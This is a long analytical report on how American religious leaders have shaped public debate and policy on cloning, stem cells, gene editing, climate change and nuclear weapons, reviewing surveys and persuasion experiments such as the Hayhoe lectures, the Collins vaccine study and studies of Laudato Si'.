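In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice on human cloning. The commission heard from religious thinkers and gave their views a chapter of its report. In June it concluded that creating a child by cloning was morally unacceptable "at this time", as Religion News Service (1997) reported. Its main reason was the danger to the child and the mother. Many believers thought cloning a person would be wrong even if it were perfectly safe, but a ban based on safety might lapse as the technique improved.

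A year later scientists first grew stem cells from human embryos. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to treat diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries. But extracting them destroys the embryo. Catholic bishops and conservative evangelicals already believed that an embryo is a human life, because they had spent decades opposing abortion. Their members had heard the argument before, and organisations with money and lobbyists were ready to make it, so much of the opinion about stem cells was already firm.

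George W. Bush had said during his 2000 campaign that he opposed research that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001 he announced that the federal government would pay for research only on stem cell lines that already existed. A line is a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) describes the existing lines as ones for which "the life and death decision has already been made". Bush counted more than sixty existing lines, but researchers could eventually obtain only about twenty. Private companies could carry on as before.

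Opponents of abortion disagreed about the compromise. Baptist Press reported that the National Right to Life Committee and Focus on the Family applauded it, while the Family Research Council and Land's agency criticised it. Land, a leader of the Christian Right, feared that it would create pressure to destroy more embryos, but he praised Bush for setting up a council on bioethics. He hoped the council would lead to a permanent federal commission, modelled on the old Atomic Energy Commission, to oversee stem cells, cloning and genetic engineering.

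Opposition to cloning united abortion opponents with some supporters of abortion rights. Some scientists wanted to clone embryos, grow them for a few days and take their stem cells for research. A bill backed by abortion opponents would have banned this along with the cloning of babies, while a rival bill from Senators Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein would have banned only the cloning of babies. *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows* (Weiss, 2002) reported that environmentalists and feminists who supported abortion rights had joined the call to stop research cloning. They feared that rich parents would soon be buying genetic advantages for their children. Richard Doerflinger, the Catholic bishops' lobbyist on the issue, told National Journal (*Cloning Begets Diverse Factions*, 2002) that his new allies added an argument that "does not rely on the pro-life argument". The National Right to Life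 Committee played down its own role so that these allies could approach liberal senators.

In July 2001 the House of Representatives passed the wider ban by 265 votes to 162. Its supporters included 21 members who usually voted for abortion rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*. The bill would have passed 244 to 183 even if all 21 had voted against it. The alliance mattered more in the Senate, where the two sides were deadlocked, but there it began to break up. Rifkin had collected 68 signatures from the left for a statement supporting a ban. Several signatories then told The American Prospect, for its article *Sins of Petition*, that they regretted signing or could not remember doing so. The historian Howard Zinn asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos. Others, such as the sociologist Herbert Gans, understood the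 issue but withdrew from a similar petition when they saw abortion opponents using it.

Patients' groups were more effective. Celebrities and families affected by disease lobbied senators directly, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion, said he could not turn away sick children "because of an ethical concept". The House again passed a ban in February 2003, by 241 votes to 155, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* records, and the Senate again did not vote on it. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Abortion opponents would not accept a bill that let scientists create embryos only to destroy them.

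Religious conservatives had more success with the president. In 2005 the House voted to fund research on newer stem cell lines, and the Senate agreed in July 2006. Bush vetoed the bill, the first veto of his presidency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Philbrick recounts in *President George W. Bush's Announcement on Stem Cells, 9 August 2001* that Bush's limits on funding lasted until President Obama removed them in March 2009. So religious conservatives shaped federal funding for almost eight years, through a president they had helped elect and who shared their view of the embryo.

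### Did theologians lose the argument, or lose their seats?

Evans (2002) offers an explanation for why official commissions kept turning religious objections into questions of safety and oversight. In *Playing God?*, he analysed writing on human genetic engineering published between 1958 and 1995 and found that the debate had become "thin". People no longer argued much about which goals were worth pursuing, and instead discussed how to reach goals that everyone supposedly shared.

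Suppose doctors learn to raise a child's intelligence by editing an embryo. A thin debate would cover whether the procedure is safe, whether the parents have given informed consent, and whether poor families could afford it. A thick debate would also cover whether parents should choose their children's abilities at all, and what they owe a child who turns out differently.

Theologians such as the Methodist Paul Ramsey had taken part in the thick debate of the 1960s, when some biologists openly hoped to improve the human species. Evans argues that scientists then risked an alarmed public asking Congress to step in. The government set up expert advisory commissions instead. Commission members were unelected, so they needed a method that looked neutral, and they adopted a short list of principles: respect people's choices, do good, avoid harm and be fair. A new profession of bioethicists applied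 the list. Arguments about God's purposes for human life did not fit it, and Evans found that it also displaced some secular arguments, such as the claim that an act is wrong whatever its results.

*Splicing Life* supports him in one respect. After hearing from the religious scholars, the commission observed that secular thinkers had raised much the same concerns, and decided that it didn't need to examine them in religious terms. It treated the letter that had prompted the study as one source of concerns among many.

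Defenders of the principles reply that a plural society needs them. A federal commission advises on laws and research that affect Baptists, Jews, Hindus and atheists alike, and it cannot expect an atheist to obey a rule whose only support is Genesis. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission adopted this approach in 1997, when it followed its chapter on religion with one on ethical principles that belong to no particular tradition. People who disagree about why suffering is bad can still agree to reduce it. Evans's critics can also point out that more people gained a say in bioethics over these decades, so a more democratic debate may have required a shared vocabulary. Evans considered this explanation and rejected it because he thinks the change came from the debate's move into government institutions.

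Both sides have a point. The patent talks showed that people with different beliefs may fail to agree when they debate the value of life directly. But a shared vocabulary did not solve the problem. In 1996 the participants could not agree on a paragraph as general as any principle, which asked only for respect for life and the relief of suffering, and for patents that respected both. The list of principles is also not entirely neutral. For someone who believes that children are gifts whom parents should not design, "respect people's choices" already decides part of the question.

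Bush's council on bioethics partly tested what a fuller moral debate could achieve. Its chairman, Leon Kass, wanted members to discuss what human dignity requires, and they did so at length. In July 2002 they unanimously recommended banning the cloning of babies and voted ten to seven for a four-year moratorium on research cloning, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The debate made their disagreement clearer but did not settle it. Congress acted on neither recommendation.

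Evans's account also covers only part of the churches' influence. While theologians were losing influence in expert commissions, religious conservatives were gaining it in the Republican Party. The theologians on the 1980s panels had persuasive arguments but few votes behind them. By 2001, Land and Doerflinger could affect a House vote or a presidential decision without convincing bioethicists.

### What people mean by "playing God"

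Religious leaders used the phrase "play God" in all these disputes, but they meant different things by it. In the 1980 letter, it meant remaking other people to fit one's own idea of humanity, a complaint about power that an atheist could share. When Land spoke in 1995 of "an attempt to be God", he meant altering living things and creating new ones, which he thought only God should do. For opponents of embryo research, it meant deciding that one human life may end for the benefit of another.

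In *Splicing Life*, the commission interpreted the phrase "playing God" as expressing awe at new knowledge and fear that people would act without understanding the consequences. It rejected the idea that interfering with nature is wrong in itself, since doctors do so whenever they prescribe glasses. That was a fair point, but few of the religious critics had objected to all interference with nature. Their strongest worry was that altering the genes of future generations imposes a decision that those generations cannot refuse and that may be impossible to undo.

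Believers also disagree about how far human creativity should go. The scholars who advised the commission called people co-creators with God, but the Southern Baptists explicitly rejected that idea in their 1995 resolution. In a 1982 address, Pope John Paul II approved of gene splicing to treat disease but condemned experiments on embryos. Many ordinary believers make a similar distinction between healing a patient and using an embryo.

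In spring 2018, Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults about editing babies' genes, a few months before the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Overall, 72% thought it appropriate to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, and 60% to reduce the risk of a disease later in life. Only 19% thought it appropriate to make a baby more intelligent.

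Pew also sorted people by religious commitment, which it measured by how often they prayed and attended services and how important religion was to them. Among the highly committed, 46% approved of gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of later disease, compared with 73% of the least committed. Opinion was less divided on treating a disease present at birth, which most highly religious people accepted. Believers and others differed little on enhancement, because four-fifths of all adults thought that raising a baby's intelligence would take technology too far. They differed more on the use of embryos: two-thirds of adults objected to gene editing if developing it meant testing on human embryos, and the objection was strongest among the most religious.

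In November 2021, Pew asked a broader question about the widespread use of gene editing to greatly reduce babies' risk of serious disease. Of the adults surveyed, 39% called it a good idea for society, 30% called it a bad idea, and 30% were not sure. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that support had fallen. Many Americans still seemed undecided more than forty years after the letter to Carter.

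The figures also help explain why some religious campaigns on biotechnology attracted wider support than others. A large majority of secular people oppose designing better babies, and Rifkin's allies on the left made use of that worry. Only a minority oppose treating babies who would be born with a serious disease, even among the highly religious. Embryo research offers cures, but by a method that many believers consider killing, and it brought the churches both their most determined supporters and their most effective opponents.

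## Which messengers have changed minds?

The 1995 appeal against gene patents and the evangelical climate campaign of 2006 both depended on long lists of religious leaders' names. The organisers hoped that politicians would take notice and that ordinary members would adopt their leaders' position. Neither campaign tested whether members would, but researchers have since tested this in experiments.

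There are reasons to expect that religious leaders can change minds about climate change. Pew Research Center found that evangelical Protestants trust clergy more than the media or politicians for information about it. *Muslim religious leaders' views of climate change*, an international survey, argues that religious leaders also have a regular audience, money and organisations, and that they may reach conservatives who are wary of climate scientists.

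Alper's *Appendix* (2022) to Pew's survey on religion and the environment describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American adults. A third of them read that Pope Francis and leaders of the National Association of Evangelicals and the National Council of Churches had spoken of a moral and religious duty to do less harm to the environment. Another third read that scientists had called for the same thing, and the rest read no introduction. Everyone then said how much harm they thought humans were doing and how much people should sacrifice today for future generations.

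The statements made almost no difference overall. People who read about the religious leaders were 1 point less likely than those who read nothing to say that humans were doing at least "quite a bit" of harm, and people who read about the scientists were 3 points more likely. Neither difference was statistically significant, and neither statement changed answers about sacrifice. Catholics saw more harm after reading either one. White evangelicals who read about the religious leaders were 10 points less likely to say that humans were causing harm, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 5 and 15 times in a hundred, so this is only weak evidence that the leaders' names put evangelicals off.

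If the hint is right, the choice of names may explain it. The NAE's founders created it in the 1940s partly as a rival to the National Council's predecessor, so a white evangelical might well take an endorsement by the pope and the National Council as a sign that the other side had taken up the cause. The endorsement was also a weak cue, because nobody in the experiment heard a leader speak.

### A climate scientist at evangelical colleges

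By 2012 Jim Ball, who had led the 2006 campaign, was calling it a "fool's errand" to try to reach conservative evangelicals on climate change, according to the law professor John Murdock. Katharine Hayhoe, the evangelical climate scientist, kept lecturing to them anyway, and two studies measured the effects of her lectures.

For *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (2017), Webb and Hayhoe questioned 88 undergraduates at Houghton College, an evangelical college in rural New York, before and after a lecture by Katharine Hayhoe. Doug Hayhoe, the study's second author, is her father. One group heard her in person, another watched a recording, and a third watched the recording without the part in which she answers common misconceptions. All three groups moved significantly towards accepting climate science, and none moved significantly more than the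 others.

WWRN's *Study*, a reposted news article, gives the share of students whose answers changed on each question. After the lecture, 48% were more inclined to accept that the world is warming and 39% that humans are the cause. About half were more worried, and 67% expected more harm than before. Most of the others didn't change their answers. The figures count any change, so a student who went from fairly sure to very sure counts the same as one who gave up outright denial. With about thirty students in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference between the three versions.

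Doug Hayhoe, Mark Bloom and Brian Webb then repeated the test at Houghton, Dallas Baptist University in Texas and Tyndale University College in Toronto (*Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change*, 2019). Students watched a recording of a lecture Katharine Hayhoe gave at Houghton in 2015. Some saw a long version, which set the science in a Christian framework, and others saw a shorter one with only the science. The survey used six questions from a standard instrument that sorts Americans by how alarmed they are about global warming.

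After the lecture, students at all three colleges changed their answers significantly on almost every question. Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019) reports that the share of Dallas Baptist students who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87%. Dallas Baptist had the most conservative students of the three, so politics did not stop them from responding to the lecture. Fewer of them had accepted global warming beforehand, so more of them could change their minds.

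The Dallas Baptist students answered the questions again a month later, and on most questions they were still significantly more accepting than they had been at the start. Most experiments in this field have shorter follow-ups. This one covers only one college, and nobody knows what the students thought a year later.

Removing the Christian content from the lecture made no difference, except on one question about Christian responsibility. Doug Hayhoe and his colleagues concluded that the setting may matter more than religious content. They think that when an evangelical college shows students a lecture sponsored by one of its own faculty, it is already telling them that a Christian may believe it. Doug Hayhoe told Physics World that a climate scientist not known to be an evangelical might do just as well if she were an equally good speaker and a church or Christian college invited her.

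It is plausible that having an evangelical college as host helped the lecture change minds, but the study did not test this. Every student watched the same gifted speaker at an evangelical college, and some may have known she was an evangelical whether or not she mentioned it. The results would look the same if the host had contributed nothing and the students had simply never heard the evidence clearly explained. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the recording to similar students in different settings, for instance under the name of a Christian college and under the name of an environmental group.

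The published abstract also doesn't mention a control group that answered the questions twice without seeing a lecture. Such a group would show how much answers change without one, though a 36-point change in an afternoon would be unlikely. A bigger worry is that students who have just watched a lecture at their own college know which answer the college wants and may give it to be polite. The results after a month reduce this worry, since students who were only being polite should mostly have returned to their earlier answers by then.

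Calvin Beisner, the founder of the Cornwall Alliance, which opposed the 2006 campaign, argued in The Christian Post's *What if evangelical students heard more than one side* that students who hear only one side of an argument will naturally move towards it, so the result was unsurprising. He also noted that the paper never disclosed that its lead author was the lecturer's father, and he repeated an old challenge to Katharine Hayhoe to debate at an evangelical college, with a scientist, an economist and a theologian on each side.

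He was right that readers should have been told about the family tie. His main complaint, that the lecture gave only one side, is weaker as a point about teaching, because giving equal time to both sides on whether humans are warming the planet would misrepresent the evidence. But it is a good point about what the experiment can predict. The studies measured the effect of an hour with no opposing view, and outside the lecture hall evangelicals do hear the other side, often every day and from broadcasters they trust.

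Beisner also quoted the paper's closing recommendation. Doug Hayhoe and his colleagues thought evangelical groups concerned about the climate were having less effect than the Cornwall Alliance, and called for a new, broad evangelical alliance that would "speak with one voice". Ball had tried to build something very similar in 2006.

### A doctor who shares the patient's faith

The clearest test of whether a messenger's religion matters concerned COVID-19 vaccines. *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians, all at least moderately religious, who were recruited online in May and June 2021. Every participant read a short biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about the vaccines' safety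 and effectiveness, and read an essay about doctors' support for the vaccines.

The researchers randomly assigned some participants to versions that also mentioned religion. In these, the biography identified Collins as a Christian, he began the video by declaring his "trust in Jesus as the source of all truth", and the essay added that many medical experts are people of faith. The speaker and the medical facts were the same for everyone, so only the religious content can explain a difference between the groups. The table shows how much the religious content added on 100-point scales.

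| What participants reported | Points added by the religious signal | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to get vaccinated | 1.5 | 0.2 to 2.7 |
| Willingness to encourage family and friends | 1.7 | 0.3 to 3.1 |
| Trust in Collins | 8.4 | 6.1 to 10.7 |
| Belief that Collins shared their values | 14.2 | 12.1 to 16.3 |

Participants felt much closer to Collins after the video but were only slightly more willing to follow his advice. The gains were larger among the more religious, the group health officials found hardest to persuade. Chu and his colleagues asked about intentions right after the video and did not check who later got vaccinated or whether the extra trust lasted.

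The large rise in perceived shared values fits John Evans's view that believers object to scientists' morals more than to their facts. The researchers estimated that feeling Collins shared their values should have raised people's intention to get vaccinated by 3.4 points, more than twice the total gain. That estimate is probably too high, because people who warm to a speaker tend to rate him well on everything. If it were right, the religious signal would also have lowered intentions by about 2 points in some other way, perhaps by making Collins seem less of a scientist.

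Collins's faith made a difference in the vaccine study, while the Christian content of Hayhoe's lecture mostly did not, possibly because the audiences differed. The vaccine participants were strangers on the internet, with no reason to think a government doctor shared their faith until he told them. Hayhoe's students were sitting in a Christian college, where the setting may already have signaled shared faith, leaving the lecture's Christian content little to add. That would support Doug Hayhoe's idea about the host, but nobody has yet run the experiment that would confirm it.

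### Conservative speakers for Republican voters

If party explains more of the doubt about climate change than religion does, a fellow Republican might be a better messenger than a fellow believer. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, told The Christian Science Monitor (*GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*) that in Congress he knew nothing about climate change except that Al Gore, a Democrat, favoured action, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me". Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee helped change his mind. He lost his seat in a Republican primary in 2010, and has since helped make advertisements about climate change for Republican viewers.

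For a month, Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson and colleagues showed online video advertisements about climate change to conservative voters in Missouri's second congressional district and Georgia's seventh. The Journalist's Resource summarised their paper. The researchers picked these districts for their even mix of Republicans and Democrats, according to Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*. The speakers in the videos included Inglis, Katharine Hayhoe and a retired air force general.

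Basis' *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* reports that belief in climate change rose by seven percentage points among the Republicans whom an ad campaign targeted, and that some Democrats shifted the same way. Pollsters questioned 1,600 people before and after the campaign, including a randomly chosen control group who did not see it. The control group matters because a hurricane or a speech by the president could have shifted opinion in the same month. Basis sells advertising technology and has an interest in a good result, but the trial's design was sound.

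A seven-point gain is large for a month of online videos, but much smaller than the 27-point fall in Republican acceptance of climate science between 2007 and 2009. The second survey also came too soon to show whether the gain would last. Goldberg and his colleagues warned that a change in beliefs does not always change behaviour or support for policies.

It is unclear from the trial how much the messengers mattered. The videos combined conservative speakers with arguments that the researchers had chosen for conservatives, and no group of voters heard the same arguments from a different kind of speaker, such as a Democratic senator. The trial's design also did not take the voters' religion into account. Many of the Republicans in suburban Georgia and Missouri are no doubt evangelicals, but the result is for Republicans of any religion.

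### What clergy believe, and what churchgoers think they believe

Katharine Hayhoe, Collins and Inglis are national figures, but most churchgoers hear from a local pastor. *Most Christian American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (Syropoulos and Sparkman, 2025) examines what local clergy think about climate change and whether their congregations know. It combines an existing survey of 1,600 religious leaders, most of them Christian, with two new surveys.

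Nearly 90% of the leaders said humans contribute to climate change, with about 60% calling humans a major cause and another 30% a minor one. Roughly half had never discussed the subject with their congregation, and only a quarter had mentioned it more than once or twice.

The clergy answered the survey between February 2019 and June 2020, most of them online, according to the *National Survey of Religious Leaders Codebook* (Chaves, Holleman and colleagues, 2022). An article for general readers by Syropoulos and Sparkman, *Research shows that a majority of Christian religious leaders accept the reality*, instead dates the data to 2023 and 2024. The question about sermons on climate change covered only the previous twelve months, so "never" means "not in the past year".

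The sample is unusually good for research on clergy. Interviewers asked a national cross-section of adults where they worshipped, then contacted the leaders of those congregations. About half of the head clergy answered, but only 17% of their paid assistants did.

Syropoulos and Sparkman asked 987 Christians to estimate what share of religious leaders believe in human-caused climate change. The estimates were 39 to 45 percentage points too low. People whose own leader talked about climate change were more willing to discuss it with fellow churchgoers and to attend events about it. This is a correlation, and it could arise because people who care about the climate choose churches where the minister does too.

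In the third step, an experiment with another 959 Christians, the researchers told some participants the real percentage of leaders who accept human-caused climate change, both nationally and in their own denomination. Boston College's *Climate silence* reports that about half the sample received this information. These participants had a more accurate picture of their leaders' views than the rest, and thought that more of their fellow members accepted climate change and would be open to talking about it. They were also more likely to say that action on climate change was consistent with their church's values, and that voting for a politician who would not act was inconsistent with them.

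These are all beliefs about other people or about what a church stands for. The experiment did not show that anyone became more worried, changed their vote or raised the subject after a service. ASU News' *Majority of American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (2025) reports that people felt more comfortable talking about climate change with their congregation in some liberal and moderate churches but not in conservative ones.

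### What counts as believing

The 90% figure counts leaders as believers even if they think humans are a minor cause of climate change. Climate scientists attribute essentially all recent warming to humans, so a pastor who calls the human part minor is rejecting the main finding. Such a pastor also has little reason to support emissions cuts.

Mark Chaves, the sociologist who directed the clergy survey, and his team reported on the 890 respondents who led their congregations. They counted clergy as accepting the science only if they called humans a major cause of climate change. By that measure, 78% of white evangelical clergy rejected the science, compared with 27% of Black Protestant clergy and 21% of mainline clergy, according to Religion News Service's *Are evangelical clergy outliers on science?*. Boston College, using the same survey, reports that more than 80% of evangelical or fundamentalist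 leaders believe humans contribute to climate change. Both figures can be true if more than half of evangelical clergy think humans are a minor cause.

The choice of line also affects how wrong churchgoers were. They guessed that about half of religious leaders believe in human-caused climate change, which is far below the 90% who accept any human role but only about 10 to 15 points below the 60% who call humans a major cause. Some churchgoers probably had this stricter meaning in mind, because in ordinary talk "believing in human-caused climate change" means thinking that humans are mostly responsible.

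The experiment is harder to apply to evangelicals. Participants learned that a large majority of leaders accept human-caused climate change, which is true in the broad sense. Telling white evangelicals that about one in five of their clergy call humans a major cause might well strengthen doubt. Syropoulos and Sparkman have shown that churchgoers adjust their idea of what their church stands for when they learn what its leaders think, which could increase or reduce doubt.

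### Why clergy stay silent

Syropoulos and Sparkman expected clergy to keep quiet mainly when their congregations were more conservative than they were. But Sparkman told Boston College that silence was common whether or not leaders thought their politics differed from their members'.

In *The climate conversation many US pastors avoid* (Walker, 2026), Syropoulos suggests several other reasons why clergy may not discuss climate change. Some may accept the science but feel no duty to preach about it, while others may feel they know too little or think it isn't their job. The subject is also heavily politicised in the United States. The survey asked clergy how often they discussed climate change, not why they didn't, so these are his suggestions.

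Some ministers have faced the opposition that others fear. Ken Taylor, who preaches on the environment at a Lutheran church in Maryland, told Walker that "a very loud minority" ask why he brings politics into the pulpit, and that some people have left over it. He still preaches on the subject, and often invites members who know more about it to speak in his place. Bradley Mattson, an Episcopal priest in Pennsylvania, has had less trouble. He began by giving people fresh vegetables, moved on to pollinators and herb gardens, and only later involved his church in protecting the local watershed.

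Taylor and Mattson both belong to mainline denominations, where clergy and congregants differ most. Religion Unplugged's *Evangelical Clergy Largely Reject Human-Caused Climate Change* reports that 53% of mainline clergy consider themselves more liberal than their congregants. A mainline minister who speaks about the climate may therefore be telling members something they don't already believe, and may risk something by doing so.

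Among evangelical clergy, by contrast, 74% say their politics are about the same as their congregation's, Baptist News Global reports. Fear of conflict can't explain much of the silence in churches where pastor and members agree, and a pastor who thinks humans are a minor cause of warming has no urgent reason to mention it. If these pastors did preach about climate change, most would presumably say what they believe, that the climate is changing and people have little to do with it.

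However, no more than about one in eight regular churchgoers in any major Christian tradition told Pew that sermons often or always express the concern that climate policies give the government too much power. Pew Research Center (2026) found that when churchgoers hear their clergy speak about the environment, they generally hear that it needs protecting, rather than criticism of environmental regulations. Doctrine alone doesn't explain why some pastors doubt that humans are a major cause of climate change. Evangelical and Black Protestant clergy are about equally likely to believe that God made the world in six days (75% and 73%), but they differ by about 50 percentage points on whether humans are a major cause. Chaves told Religion News Service that clergy's differences over climate change suggest a stronger connection to party politics than to theology.

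## Can a pope or a bishops' conference change what members think?

Catholic leaders have far more formal authority over their members than evangelical leaders do. If any religious leaders can change what their members think about a dangerous technology, the pope and his bishops should be able to.

The American bishops published a letter on nuclear weapons in 1983, and Pope Francis published one on climate change and other environmental damage in 2015. Social scientists have treated both as natural experiments because each came out on a known date, so they could compare opinion before and after.

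### The letter on nuclear weapons

In May 1983, after nearly two years of drafting, the bishops voted 238 to 9 to adopt *The Challenge of Peace*. They argued that no goal could justify the indiscriminate killing that a nuclear war would bring, as Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* reported. They accepted a country's right to defend itself but doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. They also backed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. President Reagan was then increasing military spending, and the White House chose a Catholic writer to prepare a polite rebuttal, according to U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988).

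Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, argued in the National Catholic Reporter in April 1985 that the letter had worked. He used the General Social Survey, a national poll in which interviewers asked Americans whether the country spends too much on "the military, armaments and defense". They asked this in spring 1983, shortly before the bishops voted, and again a year later. Greeley found that opposition to weapons spending among Catholics had risen by 20%.

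In *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Wald checked Greeley's claim. The survey interviews a new sample of people each year, so Greeley had compared two groups of Catholics without tracking whether any individual changed their mind. The question also covered all military spending, while the bishops wrote mainly about nuclear weapons. Wald thought the question was therefore a poor basis for Greeley's conclusion, though he acknowledged that the bishops had also called for cuts in non-nuclear weapons.

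Greeley's sample was also small. In 1984 the survey's directors tried three wordings, each on a third of the respondents, and Greeley used only the third who heard the old question, which probably included little more than a hundred Catholics. Wald added the people who had answered a question about "national defense", since their answers followed the same pattern, and got almost the same rise. But two other scholars, Kenski and Lockwood, found that Catholics differed significantly from Protestants only on the old wording, and concluded that religion made little difference to opinion on defence. Wald replied that the old question was better because it was more precise. He may be right, but an effect that depends on the wording is less certain than Greeley suggested.

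Wald's other evidence supports the idea that the letter had some effect. Catholics' views on other kinds of government spending stayed about the same, so they had not simply become more liberal. The Catholics with the strongest ties to their church responded most, although in earlier decades devout Catholics had tended to be more nationalistic than other Catholics. Comparing Catholics with Protestants also helps rule out, as the cause, events that affected everybody, such as *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that about 100 million Americans watched in November 1983.

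Wald called the reaction to the letter "sharp but short-lived". By 1985 Gallup found Catholics about five points more likely than Protestants to say that the country spent too much on defence, roughly the same gap as before the letter.

### How many Catholics heard the bishops

Four years after the letter, fewer than a third of Catholics said they knew of it. Jim Castelli, who wrote a book about the letter, told U.S. Catholic that this figure was misleading because publicity had peaked in 1983. He pointed to a University of Notre Dame study from that year in which 92% of Catholics supported a freeze, compared with 70% to 84% in Gallup polls between 1982 and 1984, and credited the letter with the difference. But the Notre Dame researchers surveyed parishioners, who are more involved in the Church than the self-described Catholics in a Gallup poll, so some of the difference must come from who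 was surveyed.

Gallup's figures also show that most Catholics supported a freeze before the bishops voted, so the bishops were not asking the majority to change their minds. Castelli himself said that bishops very often take positions that most American Catholics already hold.

Few Catholics heard about the letter in church. In a survey of the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, cited by Wald, only 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In a 1989 national survey, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70% had received guidance from clergy on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. The bishops' conference sent out information but gave parishes no programme for discussing it. While the bishops were drafting the letter, the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann warned in Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* that it would have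 little long-term effect if it ended up "stuck in a file cabinet some place".

The bishops' arguments and the news coverage may have persuaded people more than the bishops' authority did. Wald cites two studies, an experiment and a survey around Muncie, Indiana, by Tamney and Johnson (1985), *Christianity and the Nuclear Issue*. In both, people who knew the message came from the bishops were neither more nor less likely to accept it. Wald still judged the letter a relative success, because campaigns of any kind rarely change opinion.

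### Conservatives who had heard of *Laudato Si'*

On 18 June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'* ("Praise be to you"), the first encyclical devoted to the environment. He wrote that there was a very solid scientific consensus that the climate was warming, that the poor would suffer most, and that countries urgently needed policies to cut emissions drastically. Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical in 2026, which Holquin (2026) discusses in *Receiving Magnifica Humanitas*.

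American Catholics were already divided by party on climate change before the encyclical, when 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were causing it. Prominent Republican Catholics rejected the pope's message. Jeb Bush, who was running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope, and the former senator Rick Santorum advised leaving science to the scientists. They gave conservative Catholics a way to disagree with the pope without feeling disloyal to the Church.

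In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) analysed telephone interviews with 2,755 adults, including 711 extra Catholics recruited to make comparisons among Catholics more reliable. Half the interviews took place in the week before the encyclical's release and half in the two weeks after. The researchers asked people whether they had heard of the encyclical, how serious climate change was, what caused it, and what most scientists believed about it.

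On average, people who knew of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than people who did not, but they were more divided. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics and non-Catholics showed the same pattern. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also rated the pope as less credible on climate change than other conservative Catholics did. The differences were small.

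In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, Li said that the pope's call on climate change had "backfired" with conservatives. The researchers think conservative Catholics felt pulled between their church and their political allies, and resolved the conflict by deciding that the pope was not a reliable guide on the subject.

### Why this comparison cannot prove a backfire

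People who have heard of a pope's letter may differ from people who have not, regardless of its effect on them. For example, in a hypothetical parish of 100 conservatives, 40 listen to political talk radio every day. Before the pope publishes a letter on climate change, 80% of the listeners and 40% of the others doubt that humans are warming the climate. The letter changes nobody's mind. The radio hosts complain about it all week, so 30 of the 40 listeners hear of it, but only 10 of the other 60 do.

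| Number who doubt | Heard of the letter | Had not heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio listeners | 24 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Other members | 4 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| **Everyone** | **28 of 40 (70%)** | **28 of 60 (47%)** |

A pollster would find that doubt was 23 points higher among members who had heard of the letter, and might conclude that the pope had driven them away.

Li and colleagues adjusted for the news that people used, in effect comparing people within the same row. In the invented parish, that would remove the gap completely. But their crude measure recorded only whether someone had used any Fox News, conservative talk radio or conservative website in the past week. A person who heard ten minutes in a taxi scored the same as a daily listener, so some of the difference between them could remain after the adjustment.

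It is better to interview the same people before and after the letter. If the pollster had asked all 100 parishioners twice, their answers would have shown that nobody had changed their mind. Even then, people who hear of a letter may hear other things in the same months that change their views. Only an experiment that randomly chooses who reads the message can separate its effect from the effects of those other things.

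### Asking the same people twice

Li and colleagues could partly check their result, because 602 of the people they interviewed before the encyclical agreed to a second interview after it. The 175 who had learned of the encyclical by then did not become significantly more polarised about climate change, and their concern beforehand strongly predicted their concern afterwards. Conservatives again seemed to find the pope less credible after the encyclical, though conservative Catholics may have been less inclined to do so than other conservatives. With only 175 people, the researchers could easily have missed a small change in beliefs, but the evidence that the encyclical made conservatives more doubtful about climate change is much weaker than the evidence that it reduced their trust in the pope.

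*Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters* (Landrum, Lull and colleagues, 2017) used data from the same 602 people, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Landrum and her colleagues found that knowing of the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, or on whether they thought it would hurt the poor most. It did have an indirect effect, because liberals who knew of it came to see the pope as more credible, and people who found him more credible were more likely to accept his message.

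The indirect effect is hard to interpret because people tend to call a speaker credible when they already agree with him. Agreement with the pope may have led people to trust him, rather than the reverse.

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, found a clearer effect among Catholics who went to church every week. They used a different survey, which nearly 900 people answered in March 2015 and again in October. Respondents said whether Congress, the president, companies and citizens should do more or less about global warming. On a five-point scale, weekly Mass-goers moved about 0.2 points further towards wanting more action than other Catholics did, but less than 0.1 points further than people who were neither Catholic nor weekly churchgoers.

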